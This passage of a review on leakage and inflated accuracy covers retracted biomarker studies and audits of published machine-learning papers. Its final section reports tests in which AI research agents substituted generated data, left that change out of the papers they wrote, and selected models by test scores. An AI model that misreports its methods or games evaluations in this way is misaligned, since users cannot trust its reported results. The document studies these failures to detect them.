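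Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, about 1%. Removing every affected genus left the scores much the same. They attributed most of the fall in microbial reads to the critics' use of a more complete human genome, which did not exist when the original study came out. This is a good defence against a charge of carelessness, but it doesn't make the original counts correct, because any read identified as human using the better genome was already human in 2020.

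They also repeated the analysis with cleaned databases, newer methods and the critics' own procedure, and still found differences between types of cancer. These results support their general claim better than any defence of the old numbers, but can't show that the original classifiers were valid.

The editors of Nature retracted the 2020 paper on 26 June 2024. By then, other papers had cited it 610 times and a start-up called Micronoma had formed around it. According to the retraction notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the conclusions based on them no longer had support. All the authors agreed to the retraction. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, senior author Rob Knight nevertheless maintained that the major conclusions were true.

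More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. One of them, a model for predicting patients' survival and response to drugs, was retracted in December 2025. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin (2025) explain that they reanalysed their data with an updated procedure and could not reproduce their results. Another journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a paper that linked microbes to the prognosis of adrenocortical carcinoma, the cancer in the shrimp virus example, while its authors repeated their analysis. Gihawi and colleagues also mention a model of breast cancer survival that includes Methanothermus, a microbe from hot deep-sea vents.

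### What later sequencing found

In September 2025 Salzberg's group published a larger analysis of 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer. The Microbiologist reports that the group removed human DNA using two versions of the human genome but still found 323 million human reads, along with 986 million from probable contaminants. In half of the comparisons, the retracted study had counted at least 56 times as many microbial reads as the new one, and in 5% at least 9,000 times as many. The remaining microbes included several with well-known links to cancer, such as human papillomavirus in cervical cancer and Helicobacter pylori in stomach cancer. For many other types of cancer, the group found no association with microbes.

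Salzberg's group had also led the criticism, so an outside comparison is useful. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (Ma, Su and colleagues, 2026) compared the group's microbe counts with the original team's updated counts for 24 types of cancer. In 62% of the species-cancer combinations, the two datasets agreed significantly on where the species was present. For most cancer types, the microbes one group found were also more similar to those the other group found for the same cancer than to those it found for different cancers.

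Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the differences between cancers are biological. But both groups started from the same sequence data, largely from the same samples. Agreement between the groups can rule out some software errors, but not contamination that entered in a hospital or sequencing centre, which would be there whichever software the analysts used. Compared with clinical tests, both sets of counts identified papillomavirus accurately in head and neck cancer but did poorly with Helicobacter in stomach cancer and hepatitis B in liver cancer. Some types of cancer may well have characteristic microbes, but the near-perfect classifiers of 2020 are no longer evidence for them.

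### How much a strange feature proves

Larger samples would not have prevented either failure. Dataset 3 had 253 women and the microbe study had 17,625 samples, enough to rule out luck, and the artefacts were present before anyone split the data into training and test sets. Analysts can recount the microbes from a tumour's original reads, as both sides did, or correct the counts for batch effects with another method, as the original team did. But if a laboratory has run all its controls before all its patients, no reanalysis can separate the disease from the run order, and someone has to measure the samples again.

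In both cases, the critics became suspicious because a model relied on something that made no biological sense. Checking a model's most important features takes little effort. A signal lighter than any protein fragment, or a shrimp virus in an adrenal tumour, is strong evidence of a flaw, but a plausible feature is only weak reassurance. Streptococcus is an ordinary genus to find in a human sample, yet the original study had overstated its presence in bladder cancer about 16,000-fold. In dataset 3, the signals at 435.46 and 465.57 also separated every patient from every control. A molecule in blood could have either weight, so an analyst who had looked only at that pair might have seen nothing wrong.

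The check also requires access to the data. Baggerly and colleagues credit the ovarian team with making its spectra public, since nobody could have compared the three datasets otherwise. In the microbiome study, the published scores and list of genera were enough to raise suspicion, but the raw counts were needed to show that the shrimp virus wasn't there.

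## Biomarker claims undone by errors in the analysis

In other biomarker studies, the main error was in the analysis, so critics could find it by reanalyzing the same data. Examples include a blood test for preterm birth, a brain-scan test for suicidal thoughts and a method of choosing cancer drugs. None of the three had a perfect headline score, and the preterm test's was modest, but the same kinds of error can produce near-perfect scores in other data.

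### Genes that seemed to predict preterm birth

Most preterm births follow labour that starts without a known cause, so a test that predicted them would be valuable. Heng, Pennell and colleagues (2016), in *Maternal Whole Blood Gene Expression at 18 and 28 Weeks of Gestation*, measured gene activity in the blood of 165 pregnant women in Calgary, 51 of whom later gave birth preterm. One of their models used the change in gene activity between two blood samples taken about ten weeks apart. With adjustment for each woman's history of abortion and anaemia, it correctly classified 65% of the preterm births and 88% of the births at term. Its overall accuracy was about 81%, compared with 69% for predicting that every birth would be at term.

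Hornaday, Werbicki and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for the prediction of spontaneous preterm birth*, first tested spare tubes of frozen blood from most of the women. They could test seven of the model's eight genes, and two of the seven were undetectable in more than half of the samples. Four others differed between the groups in the earlier blood sample. This is weaker support for the model than it seems, because a difference that arose by chance in these women would also be present in their spare tubes.

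They then reanalysed the original data. They suspect that the 2016 team had compared the two groups across all 165 women, kept the genes that differed, and only then built and tested a model. That is the same leak as in the planted-error experiments on tumour genes. Hornaday and colleagues had made this mistake themselves in their first attempt at a replication, and noticed only when a reviewer pointed it out and the journal turned the paper down. They published the scores from both versions:

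| AUROC | Neural network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Calgary test women, genes chosen on everybody | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Calgary test women, genes chosen on training women only | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 98 women in Detroit, corrected analysis | 0.52 | 0.52 |

With the leak, the neural network scored higher on the test women (0.85) than on the women it was trained on (0.79). A model normally does better on its training cases, so the reverse is a warning sign, although it can also happen by chance when the test group is small.

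Even in the corrected analysis, a random forest had a near-perfect AUROC of 0.99 on its training data, but only 0.54 on women in the Calgary test set and 0.50 on the Detroit data. When Hornaday and colleagues shuffled the labels, the neural network still scored 0.80 on the training data, but 0.49 on the test data.

The Detroit women were younger, mostly African American and more likely to have had a previous preterm birth, so a model might fail there for reasons other than overfitting. The Calgary test scores are stronger evidence of overfitting because they come from the same population as the training data. The paper gives inconsistent descriptions of how it split the data, as ten parts in one place and two rounds of five in another, but all five kinds of model scored between 0.54 and 0.59. The choice of genes was also unstable, with no measurement ranking first more than twice in ten rounds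 of selection.

In 2016, a careful reader could have suspected the leak from the order of the steps. The abstract describes comparing the two groups and then building models based on that comparison. The only validation it mentions is a second laboratory measurement of 13 genes, which checks the measurements but not the predictions. Working out how much the leak mattered required the data, which were public, but the published correction still took nine years.

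### Suicidal thoughts in brain scans

In 2017 a team led by the psychologist Marcel Adam Just reported that a classifier could recognise suicidal thoughts from brain activity with 91% accuracy. Volunteers lay in a scanner and thought about 30 words, such as "death" and "carefree". The team compared 17 young adults who had suicidal thoughts with 17 who didn't, each time training the classifier on 33 people and testing it on the one left out. It was right about 15 people in the first group and 16 in the second. Within weeks, the Neurocritic blog post *Can a Computer Algorithm Identify Suicidal People from Brain Scans* (2017) called the results probably too good to be true and reported that machine-learning experts suspected overfitting.

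The classifier used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. Verstynen and Körding (2021) concluded in *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI* that the team had searched for the words and regions that best separated all 34 people before cross-validating the classifier, the same mistake as in the ovarian metabolite test.

There are about 32 billion ways to pick six words from 30 and five regions from 25. A classifier that guesses has about a 4 in 10 million chance of getting at least 31 of 34 people right. If the classifiers built from all these combinations were only guessing, some 12,000 would do that well on average. The team's step-by-step search tried only a tiny fraction of the combinations, but each step moved towards higher-scoring ones.

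Verstynen and Körding reran the classifier with and without the selection. With 34 people, their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Words and regions in the classifier | People classified correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The published 6 words and 5 regions | 31 of 34 | 91% |
| The published 6 words, all regions | 22 of 34 | 65% |
| All 30 words, the published 5 regions | 20 of 34 | 59% |
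| All words, all regions | 14 of 34 | 41% |

Only the last version doesn't use the test person's label to choose words or regions, and its score is compatible with guessing. The scans may still contain a signal, since many useless measurements can obscure a few useful ones. Verstynen and Körding also tried to repeat the search, but found a different set of features, with an accuracy of 32%. This failure is less informative than the table because they lacked some of the original code and used a different type of classifier for the search.

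In a test that resembled a replication, the 2017 paper's finished classifier recognised 17 of 21 people with suicidal thoughts whom the team had excluded from the main analysis because of poor scans. Dukart, Weis and colleagues (2021), in *Towards increasing the clinical applicability of machine learning biomarkers in psychiatry*, object that the test omitted 24 controls the team had also excluded. A classifier that labelled most poor scans "suicidal" would recognise most of the 21 patients too, and its errors on the controls would not appear in the published results.

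Dukart and colleagues also varied six settings in the team's code, such as the smallest group of brain points that counted as a region. For every setting, the published value gave the highest accuracy. Even with only two possible values per setting, six arbitrary choices would all be the best ones just one time in 64. But the team may not have tuned the settings on purpose. It had probably picked the words and regions with those settings in place, so changing any setting would tend to lower the accuracy.

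Readers could see the sample size, the exclusions and the unexplained choice of six words in the paper, and its supplement described the search. Critics needed the data and code to show how much the score depended on that search.

Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans* (2023) reports that the researchers defended their work against other critics in 2018 and 2021, each time pointing to a larger study under way. Verstynen wrote to them in April 2020 and sent the critique to the journal that summer. While revising their reply, they confirmed that they had tuned the classifier's features to this particular dataset, and they retracted the paper in April 2023, about five and a half years after publication. Simon Eickhoff, who had worked on the critique with Dukart, would have preferred to keep the paper online beside the criticism.

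The larger study has since been published as *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). According to *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* (Dolan, 2026), it compared 89 people who had suicidal thoughts with 65 who didn't, and its classifier was 57% to 61% accurate. Labelling all 154 people suicidal would be 58% accurate, so unless the reported figures correct for the unequal groups, the classifier did hardly better than that. The team concentrated on brain regions that earlier research had linked to thinking about oneself, which makes it less likely that they picked regions that separated the groups only by chance. There may therefore be a weak signal, but it is much weaker than the one reported in 2017.

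### Drug predictions that reached patients

The cancer-drug method did more damage because doctors used it to choose treatments. In 2006 Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University described a way to predict which chemotherapy would work for a patient. They used a standard panel of laboratory-grown human tumour cells whose responses to each drug were public. For each drug, they compared the most sensitive and most resistant cells, found the genes that differed most between them, and trained a model to classify patients' tumours by those genes. They reported success with seven common drugs. In a later study of breast cancer patients, the best predictor had an AUROC of 0.943, and the researchers suggested that such predictions might have raised the response rate from 44% to 70%.

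Baggerly and Coombes (2009), in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, used the published figures, data and software to reconstruct what the researchers had done. The two statisticians, who had also examined the ovarian protein test, found different errors for different drugs:

| Drug | What the reconstruction found |
|---|---|
| Doxorubicin | "Sensitive" and "resistant" swapped; only 84 of 122 test samples distinct |
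| Cisplatin | 41 of 45 gene names off by one row; the software did not select the other four |
| Pemetrexed | All 85 gene names off by one row; "sensitive" and "resistant" swapped |
| Cyclophosphamide | AUROC of 0.348 instead of 0.943 |
| Temozolomide | The published figure showed results for cisplatin |

The swapped labels for doxorubicin were the easiest to notice. The Duke team listed 23 of the 122 test patients as sensitive and 99 as resistant, but the study that had collected the samples listed 94 as sensitive and 28 as resistant to a closely related drug. The training labels were harder to check because the posted file didn't name its genes or cells, so Baggerly and Coombes matched all 8,958 rows to a public table. The "sensitive" group included cells called NCI/ADR-RES. "ADR-RES" stands for "adriamycin resistant", and Adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin.

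If the "sensitive" and "resistant" labels are swapped in both the training and the test data, the model's predictions match the test labels exactly as often as before. But the predictions are now backwards, so a doctor who followed them would give the drug to the patients it was least likely to help.

The shifted gene names wouldn't affect the score either. The cisplatin model used the right measurements, but the published list gave each one the name of its neighbour in the table. Four names didn't fit this pattern, and they included DNA repair genes that the researchers had cited as a biological reason why the predictor worked. Two of the four measurements weren't available on the type of chip that had supplied the data. The list for another drug, docetaxel, contained 14 genes that the software hadn't selected. An earlier study had found that these genes separated the same patients who were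 in the test set.

The result for cyclophosphamide should have puzzled a pharmacologist, because the drug has no direct effect on cells in a dish. The body must first convert it to its active form, so laboratory cells can't show who will respond to it. The researchers also used odd rules to combine predictions for several drugs. One rule added the probabilities for four drugs and subtracted their product. If each drug has a 50% chance of working, this gives 4 × 0.5 − 0.5⁴ = 1.94, which can't be a probability. The standard formula for the chance that at least one of four independent drugs works, 1 − (1 − 0.5)⁴, gives 0.94. The rule's results all exceeded 1, so the researchers rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1.

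When Baggerly and Coombes applied the general method without these errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

By then, patients were already receiving treatment based on the predictors. The Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012) describes three trials that began at Duke between October 2007 and April 2008, in which the predictors determined which chemotherapy people with lung or breast cancer received. One trial used them to choose between cisplatin and pemetrexed, the drug whose labels had been swapped in the analysis. If the method worked at all, patients could get the worse treatment because of the swap.

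Baggerly, Coombes and a colleague had published their first criticisms in 2007, a year after the original paper. The Duke team replied that its labels were accurate and its approach "reproducible and robust". It corrected the doxorubicin data in 2008, but the new list of 95 samples contained only 80 distinct ones, and six of those were listed as both sensitive and resistant. Duke suspended the trials in late 2009 and then restarted them. In July 2010 more than 30 statisticians and bioinformatics scientists wrote to the director of the National Cancer Institute about the trials, and Duke ended them that year. The journal retracted the original paper in January 2011, just over four years after publication.

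### Error or misconduct

Shifting a list by one row looks like an accident, since nobody gains from it. Baggerly and Coombes treated such mistakes as common and warned that researchers can defend false results in good faith. The genes that the software had not selected are harder to explain as an accident. Even so, reconstructing the analysis can only establish how the published numbers were produced, not what anyone intended.

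That question needed an official investigation. In November 2015, the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct, including falsifying data. For example, a grant application reported that six of 33 patients had responded to a drug, when only four had enrolled and none had responded. Potti neither admitted nor denied the findings. The findings don't mean that every error in the Duke papers was deliberate. In the brain-scan case, the retraction notice describes a flawed method, not misconduct, and Hornaday and colleagues believe the leak in the preterm study was unintentional.

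Repeating the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation exposes an accidental leak, but rerunning correct code on a falsified file gives the same false answer. To find altered labels, someone has to compare them with the original records, as Baggerly and Coombes did for doxorubicin.

After the Duke case, the National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine how to make sure that such tests are sound before they guide treatment in trials. The committee's 2012 recommendations included confirming a test on samples not used to build it, making data and code available, and finalizing every step of the calculation before a trial begins. Testing on independent samples would probably have exposed the preterm and brain-scan classifiers early, but it would not reliably catch swapped labels if the same people made the same mistake in preparing both datasets.

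### Why these cases give no error rate

Critics chose surprising or medically important claims whose data they could obtain, so these cases don't show how common such errors are. If 1,000 studies reported near-perfect scores and critics had time to reanalyse only the ten that looked worst, they might publish ten damning reports whether 50 of the 1,000 studies were flawed or 800.

Sound results rarely become case reports, because a successful check attracts little attention. Flawed studies can also go undetected if nobody can examine them. Baggerly and Coombes cite a review of 18 *Nature Genetics* papers which found that ten were impossible to reproduce even in principle, although the journal required authors to deposit their raw data. Verstynen told Retraction Watch that "probably a lot of studies" from the same period as the brain-scan paper have similar problems, but this is an informed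 guess. Estimating how common such errors are requires a survey that selects studies regardless of whether their results look suspicious.

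## What surveys of published studies found

Researchers who audit published studies for leakage usually search a database and keep every paper that fits rules they set in advance. They then ask the same questions about each paper, such as whether the team separated training and test data before choosing measurements. Some also read the code, and the most thorough auditors correct each error and rerun the analysis to see how the score changes.

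Audits that rely on a paper's text can miss a lot of leakage. *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?* rated 85 of 91 brain-imaging studies as having a low risk of leakage, but it relied on the researchers' descriptions of their own methods and acknowledges that it may have missed subtler leaks. Kapoor and Narayanan read the code behind 12 papers on predicting civil war and found leakage in four, and nobody could have spotted these errors from the papers alone.

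### Counts with and without denominators

Kapoor and Narayanan compiled their well-known totals from reviews in which other researchers had reported errors, and did not check most of the papers themselves. Their 2023 article drew on 22 reviews from 17 fields, which found leakage in 294 papers. They call this a lower bound, because fields use different names for the same mistakes and most reviewers had read only the papers, not the code. By May 2024, the running list from Princeton had grown to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers.

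These totals don't show how common leakage is, because 21 of the 41 reviews have no figure for the number of papers examined. The other 20 do, and their results vary widely. These are eight of them:

| Field and year of review | Papers reviewed | Papers with problems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law, 2023 | 171 | 156 | 91% |
| Medicine (preterm birth), 2021 | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Radiology, 2022 | 50 | 39 | 78% |
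| Computer security, 2022 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| Neuropsychiatry, 2020 | 100 | 53 | 53% |
| Radiology, 2021 | 62 | 16 | 26% |
| Medicine, 2024 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| Neuroimaging, 2021 | 122 | 18 | 15% |

Together, the 20 reviews found problems in 560 of 1,014 papers, or 55%. Without the review of law papers, the share is 48%. Neither figure is a rate for science as a whole, because reviewers often choose a field where they already suspect problems. Reviewers also look for different problems. Of the two radiology reviews, the one with the higher share lists five kinds of problem and the other lists three, and they covered different sets of papers.

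Most of the reviews also don't measure how far the published scores would fall without the leakage.

### Four papers on civil war

In a 2022 preprint from Princeton, Kapoor and Narayanan checked for leakage in studies that predict civil war. Political scientists had long used logistic regression to study why civil wars break out, and several recent papers claimed that more complex models predict them far better, in some cases almost perfectly. Kapoor and Narayanan's search found 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of them predicted civil war and tested their models on separate data, and 12 of those shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models beat logistic regression. All four had leakage, and all had appeared in leading journals.

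The best documented error is in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, by Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues. More than 95% of the values in their test set were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables had no test values. The team filled the gaps with a program that used the training data, the test data and the outcomes together. The program estimated how each variable differed between cases with and without a new war, then generated test values that fitted the test labels.

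Suppose a variable averages one standard deviation higher before a war in the training data and is missing from every test case. If the program fills in the missing values with the same difference and the usual scatter, the variable alone gives an AUROC of about 0.76. The model appears to predict wars, but the only real information in its test data is the list of wars it is supposed to predict.

After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the procedure, the random forest did no better than logistic regression. Two published critiques had missed this error, which remained in the revised code that Muchlinski and colleagues released in reply. One critique, Neunhoeffer and Sternberg's *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong*, addressed a different problem, using a single cross-validation for both tuning and testing. The other, by Yu Wang, is one of the four papers with leakage because Wang wrongly reused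 a dataset with filled-in values. Colaresi and Mahmood made the same mistake in another of the four. In the fourth, Kaufman and colleagues used variables that were stand-ins for the outcome.

The complex models lost their advantage in three of the papers. In Wang's, it shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in AUROC. Complex models may still predict wars better, because a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor test of any model, even after the correction. Scores are also imprecise because civil wars are rare. One of the papers without leakage reported an AUROC of 0.85, but its test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war, and the 95% interval runs from 0.66 to 0.95.

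### Near-perfect scores for Parkinson's disease

*Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) examined 264 studies that tried to recognise Parkinson's disease from data such as brain scans, voice recordings, handwriting or gait. Among the 252 that reported an accuracy, the best model in each study had a median accuracy of 95.3%. Forty-four studies reported 99% or more, including 16 that reported exactly 100%.

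The type of data made little difference, with medians between 91% and 97%. Pinto Neto and Pinho think it unlikely that voices, walking patterns and brain scans would all identify the disease almost perfectly in ordinary clinics, and suspect that similar mistakes raised the scores. Specialists diagnose Parkinson's correctly about 80% to 84% of the time, but they have to tell it from diseases that resemble it. Most of these models had the easier task of separating established patients from healthy people, so they could score higher than specialists without such mistakes. It is hard to say how much higher, because 161 of the 264 studies don't state how patients were diagnosed.

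Pinto Neto and Pinho rated the studies with an adapted version of PROBAST, a standard checklist for prediction models. The result depends heavily on what counts as a serious weakness:

| Questions included | Studies at high risk of bias |
|---|---|
| All | 259 (98%) |
| All except external validation | 215 (81%) |
| All except external validation and sample size | 119 (45%) |

Many of the studies counted in the 98% had too few participants or no test on independent data, so the figure doesn't mean that nearly all the studies contained a demonstrated error. The two reviewers agreed on the overall rating for 30 of the 31 studies they both assessed, but gave exactly the same answer to only 53% of the individual questions. For most types of data, they chose the 50 papers with the most citations per year, so the sample wasn't random.

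Only 20 of the 264 studies tested a model on independent data, and ten of those allow a direct comparison with the original score. Performance fell in eight and rose in two. If rises and falls were equally likely, performance would fall in at least eight of ten studies about 5% of the time. The changes in accuracy ranged from a loss of 29 percentage points to a gain of 1.8. One voice model's AUROC dropped from 0.98 to 0.78 on recordings from another collection, while the accuracy of a model based on electrical brain activity rose from 99.7% to 99.9%. Some near-perfect scores hold up on new data, but ten studies are too few to estimate how often.

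### Perfect scores on 400 kidney patients

Many teams studying chronic kidney disease have used the same public dataset of 400 patients. *Applications of Machine Learning for Early Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Van de Putte and Speeckaert, 2026) describes one study that reached 100% accuracy on it and another with an AUROC of 0.988. The second team had chosen its measurements using the same data it tested on, the same leak as in the ovarian metabolite study.

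Reusing a dataset can produce perfect scores even if every team works correctly. Suppose a team tests a model whose true accuracy is 97% on a random fifth of the dataset, or 80 patients. The model has roughly an 8% chance of getting all 80 right. If 20 teams do the same with different splits, there is about an 80% chance that at least one can report 100% accuracy.

The task may also be easy because doctors define chronic kidney disease partly by blood and urine tests, so a model that receives those results can score highly by applying the definition. Such a score could be free of error and still be of little use to a doctor who has the same results. High scores aren't limited to the small dataset, since a neural network reached 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.98 on a much larger dataset of 40,000 Colombian patients. Van de Putte and Speeckaert advise caution about the 100% result but don't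 establish that an error caused it.

### Where psychiatry's 95% came from

Walle and Bargshady write in their 2026 review, *Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, that small psychiatric imaging studies have reported accuracies of up to 95%, while large ones get 60% to 65% on the same question. Both figures appear in a paper the review cites, *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* (Flint, Cearns and colleagues, 2021), but the 95% there did not come from any published small study.

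Flint and colleagues had brain scans of 934 people with depression and 934 healthy people. A simple classifier trained and tested on all of them was 61% accurate. To imitate small studies, the team then drew 20 people at random and cross-validated a classifier on them. Across 1,000 such samples, accuracy ranged from 10% to 95%. With samples of 100 people, it ranged from 35% to 81%.

The 60% to 65% comes from a competition in which 49 teams tried to recognise depression in scans of 2,240 people. Flint and colleagues took their data from the same collection, and for comparison they cite small published studies with accuracies of 80% or more. The gap between small and large studies is therefore closer to 20 points than to 30. *From multivariate methods to an AI ecosystem* mentions another large collection, with more than 3,400 people, in which accuracies were only 50% to 60%.

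Further experiments showed that the small number of test cases was the cause. When Flint and colleagues trained a single classifier on 1,254 people and tested it on random groups of 20, its accuracy ranged from 35% to 95%. Luck explains even the highest score, since a classifier that is right 61% of the time gets at least 19 of 20 people right about once in 1,400 attempts. When they trained on 20 people but tested on 300, no classifier scored above 69%.

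### Why small studies report higher accuracy

Published studies with larger samples tend to report lower accuracy, as Varoquaux noted for brain imaging, even though more training data should make a model better. In the Parkinson's review, the rank correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.22 over 209 studies, where −1 would mean every larger study scored lower and 0 would mean no trend. Flint and colleagues cite stronger correlations from an earlier analysis of brain-imaging studies: −0.34 for schizophrenia, −0.32 for depression and −0.43 for ADHD.

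Luck alone would make the results of small studies vary more widely around the same average. It makes small studies report higher accuracy on average if low scores go unpublished, or if teams report the best of several models. In the experiment with depressed patients, 13% of the samples of 20 people gave an accuracy of at least 70%, compared with 2% of the samples of 100. If journals accepted only results that high, most of the studies they published would be small ones with lucky results.

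Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, propose a more charitable explanation for the higher accuracy of small studies, which is that their patients are more alike. In schizophrenia, small imaging studies reached 90% accuracy or more, while the best accuracy in studies with over 150 people per group was below 70%. A small study can recruit patients of similar age, from one area and at the same stage of illness, and their brains may differ from healthy ones in similar ways.

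Schnack and Kahn measure how well a model separates two groups by *d*, the distance between their average scores in standard deviations, which gives an accuracy of Φ(d/2). If two kinds of patient share a fraction *f* of the brain differences that the model uses, then

*d* in a new sample of the other kind = f × d

*d* in a mixed sample of both kinds = √((1 + f)/2) × d

If a model is 90% accurate on a uniform sample and *f* is one half, its accuracy falls to about 74% on patients of the other kind, even though the original study contained no mistakes. A model trained on both kinds together would still reach 87%, or 82% if the two kinds shared nothing. A drop to below 70% therefore requires many kinds of patient with little in common. Flint and colleagues object that their own small samples were random, and so no more uniform than the full group, yet still gave very high scores. This shows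 that high scores don't require uniform patients, but uniformity may still contribute to them in real studies, which rarely recruit at random.

Overfitting and leakage can produce the same trend, because using all the data to choose measurements inflates the score most when samples are few. The Parkinson's studies offer some evidence for this. The correlation was −0.38 among studies that relied on cross-validation and −0.01 among those that set aside a single test set. If selective publication of lucky results fully explained the trend, it should be at least as strong with single test sets, which usually contain fewer cases. Its absence suggests something went wrong in the cross-validation. But the two groups of studies may differ in other ways, and Pinto Neto and Pinho treat the pattern as only one indication among several. The correlation also varied with the type of data, from −0.39 for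 electrical brain activity to +0.18 for brain imaging.

### Comparing the scores of flawed and sound studies

Few surveys record both papers' flaws and their scores, so we can rarely check whether near-perfect papers are flawed more often than ordinary ones. The civil war papers allow a crude comparison. All four papers that claimed a large advantage for complex models had leakage, and Kapoor and Narayanan reported none in the other eight. If leakage were unrelated to those claims, the four flawed papers would be exactly these four only once in 495 times. But 12 papers on one topic are a very narrow basis for a general conclusion.

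*Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 articles on detecting schizophrenia from EEG, which records electrical activity in the brain. The articles contained 119 model evaluations, of which 74 had leakage, 25 had none and 20 were too poorly described to judge. The median accuracy was 97% with leakage and 86% without.

These figures allow a rough real-world version of the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. Half of the 74 leaky evaluations, or 37, scored at least 97%. Only a quarter of the 25 clean ones, about six, scored above 92%. If every evaluation reported an accuracy, at least 86% of those that scored 97% or more had leakage, compared with 75% of all evaluations the reviewers could judge. Leakage was therefore more likely when a score was near-perfect, but in this field it was likely at any score.

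The leaky studies may also have used easier data, in which case leakage would not explain the whole 11-point gap. A comparison on a single dataset avoids this problem. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* describes one by Yagis and colleagues, who used brain scans made up of many images, or slices, per person. Accuracy was 94% when they divided the slices at random, which could put images of the same brain in both the training and test sets, and 66% when they kept each person's slices in the same set.

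## Controlled tests of AI research agents

Investigators who build or corrupt a dataset themselves know in advance what score a sound analysis would give, which a survey of published papers can rarely establish. They can therefore check an AI research agent's score against the right answer. Such checks are useful because agents that analyse data can reach falsely optimistic conclusions that their users find hard to detect, as Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues warn in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*.

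### A puzzle with a known maximum score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that can turn a research question into a finished paper without human help. Both rely on language models, which may have seen public datasets and their answers during training. To rule out high scores from memory, Luo and colleagues invented a puzzle in which a hidden rule determines whether a row of coloured shapes should be labelled "accept" or "reject". A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems received 20,000 rows for training, 5,000 for validation (comparing models during development) and 10,000 for testing.

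Luo and colleagues then secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels, sometimes in all three parts of the data and sometimes only in the validation and test parts. This put the label-noise ceiling at 80% or 70%, so a clearly higher score would suggest that the system had used the test labels. On 10,000 cases, a perfect model's score would rarely differ from the ceiling by more than one percentage point by chance. They also told the systems that the best earlier method had scored exactly 80% or 70%, which put some pressure on the systems to cheat.

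In one run, Agent Laboratory trained a model on correct labels and reported 99.64% accuracy on them. A fifth of the test labels had been flipped, so a model that predicted the true label equally often on the test cases would be expected to score 79.8%. The reported test score was very close to this, at 79.79%.

### Runs that beat the maximum

Each system did 20 runs, and six of the 40 scored above the ceiling. Luo and colleagues concluded that neither system had accessed the test labels. Instead, the systems had used only part of the data they were given or generated new data. The table lists the runs in which Luo and colleagues report this problem, including one that scored below the ceiling.

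| System | Ceiling | Reported test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 66.0% |
| Agent Laboratory | 70% | 71.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 80.3% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 80% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 97.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 70% | 100% |

The 71.0% came from a run on a subset of the data and could be luck. If the subset had 1,000 test cases, a perfect model would score at least 71% about a quarter of the time. Luck is unlikely to explain the scores of 100%, because even on a subset of only 50 cases with a fifth of the labels flipped, a perfect model would match every label about once in 70,000 attempts. Those scores more likely came from new data, in which no labels had been flipped.

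According to its logs, Agent Laboratory generated data to make training or prototyping faster. Neither of its two papers from these runs disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2 also sometimes failed to disclose it, so a reader would have seen a score for a benchmark on which the system had never properly tested its model. Luo and colleagues don't count this as leakage, but it resembles a type of leakage Kapoor and Narayanan describe, in which the test set doesn't represent the population the claim is about.

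The run that scored 66.0% had also used invented data, which could not be detected from its score. A model that had memorised the labels of half the test cases and guessed the rest would score about 75%, which is unremarkable when the ceiling is 80%. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, so a system this weak could raise its score a lot by using the test data without the result looking suspicious. Ruling that out requires checking the code and logs as well as the score.

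### Choosing the winner by its test score

Both systems try several experiments and then use a language model to choose which one to develop or report. Luo and colleagues suspected that this choice relied on test scores, which should not be used to select a model.

Luo and colleagues took 20 research projects and picked five candidates from each, ranked from best to worst. The ranking was the same for training, validation and test scores, so a system that picked the top candidate might have been relying on any of them. The researchers therefore made a second version with the test scores reversed and everything else unchanged. The candidate with the best training and validation scores now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would choose as before. Each system made 200 choices in each version.

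| System and candidate, ranked by training and validation scores | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best candidate | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst candidate | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best candidate | 82% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst candidate | 0% | 49% |

The AI Scientist v2 followed the test scores more closely. Agent Laboratory still chose the best candidate more often than any other candidate, but much less often than before. The 200 choices came from only 20 projects, so they weren't fully independent, but shifts this large are hard to attribute to chance.

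When the systems choose a model by its test score, the winning score tends to be too high, even if a poor test score is a sensible reason to distrust a model that did well in training. This happened with the best of Boulesteix and Strobl's 124 variants. If five independent models each had a true accuracy of 70%, the best test score would overstate accuracy by only about half a percentage point on average with 10,000 test cases, but by about eight points with 40 cases, as in many biomarker studies.

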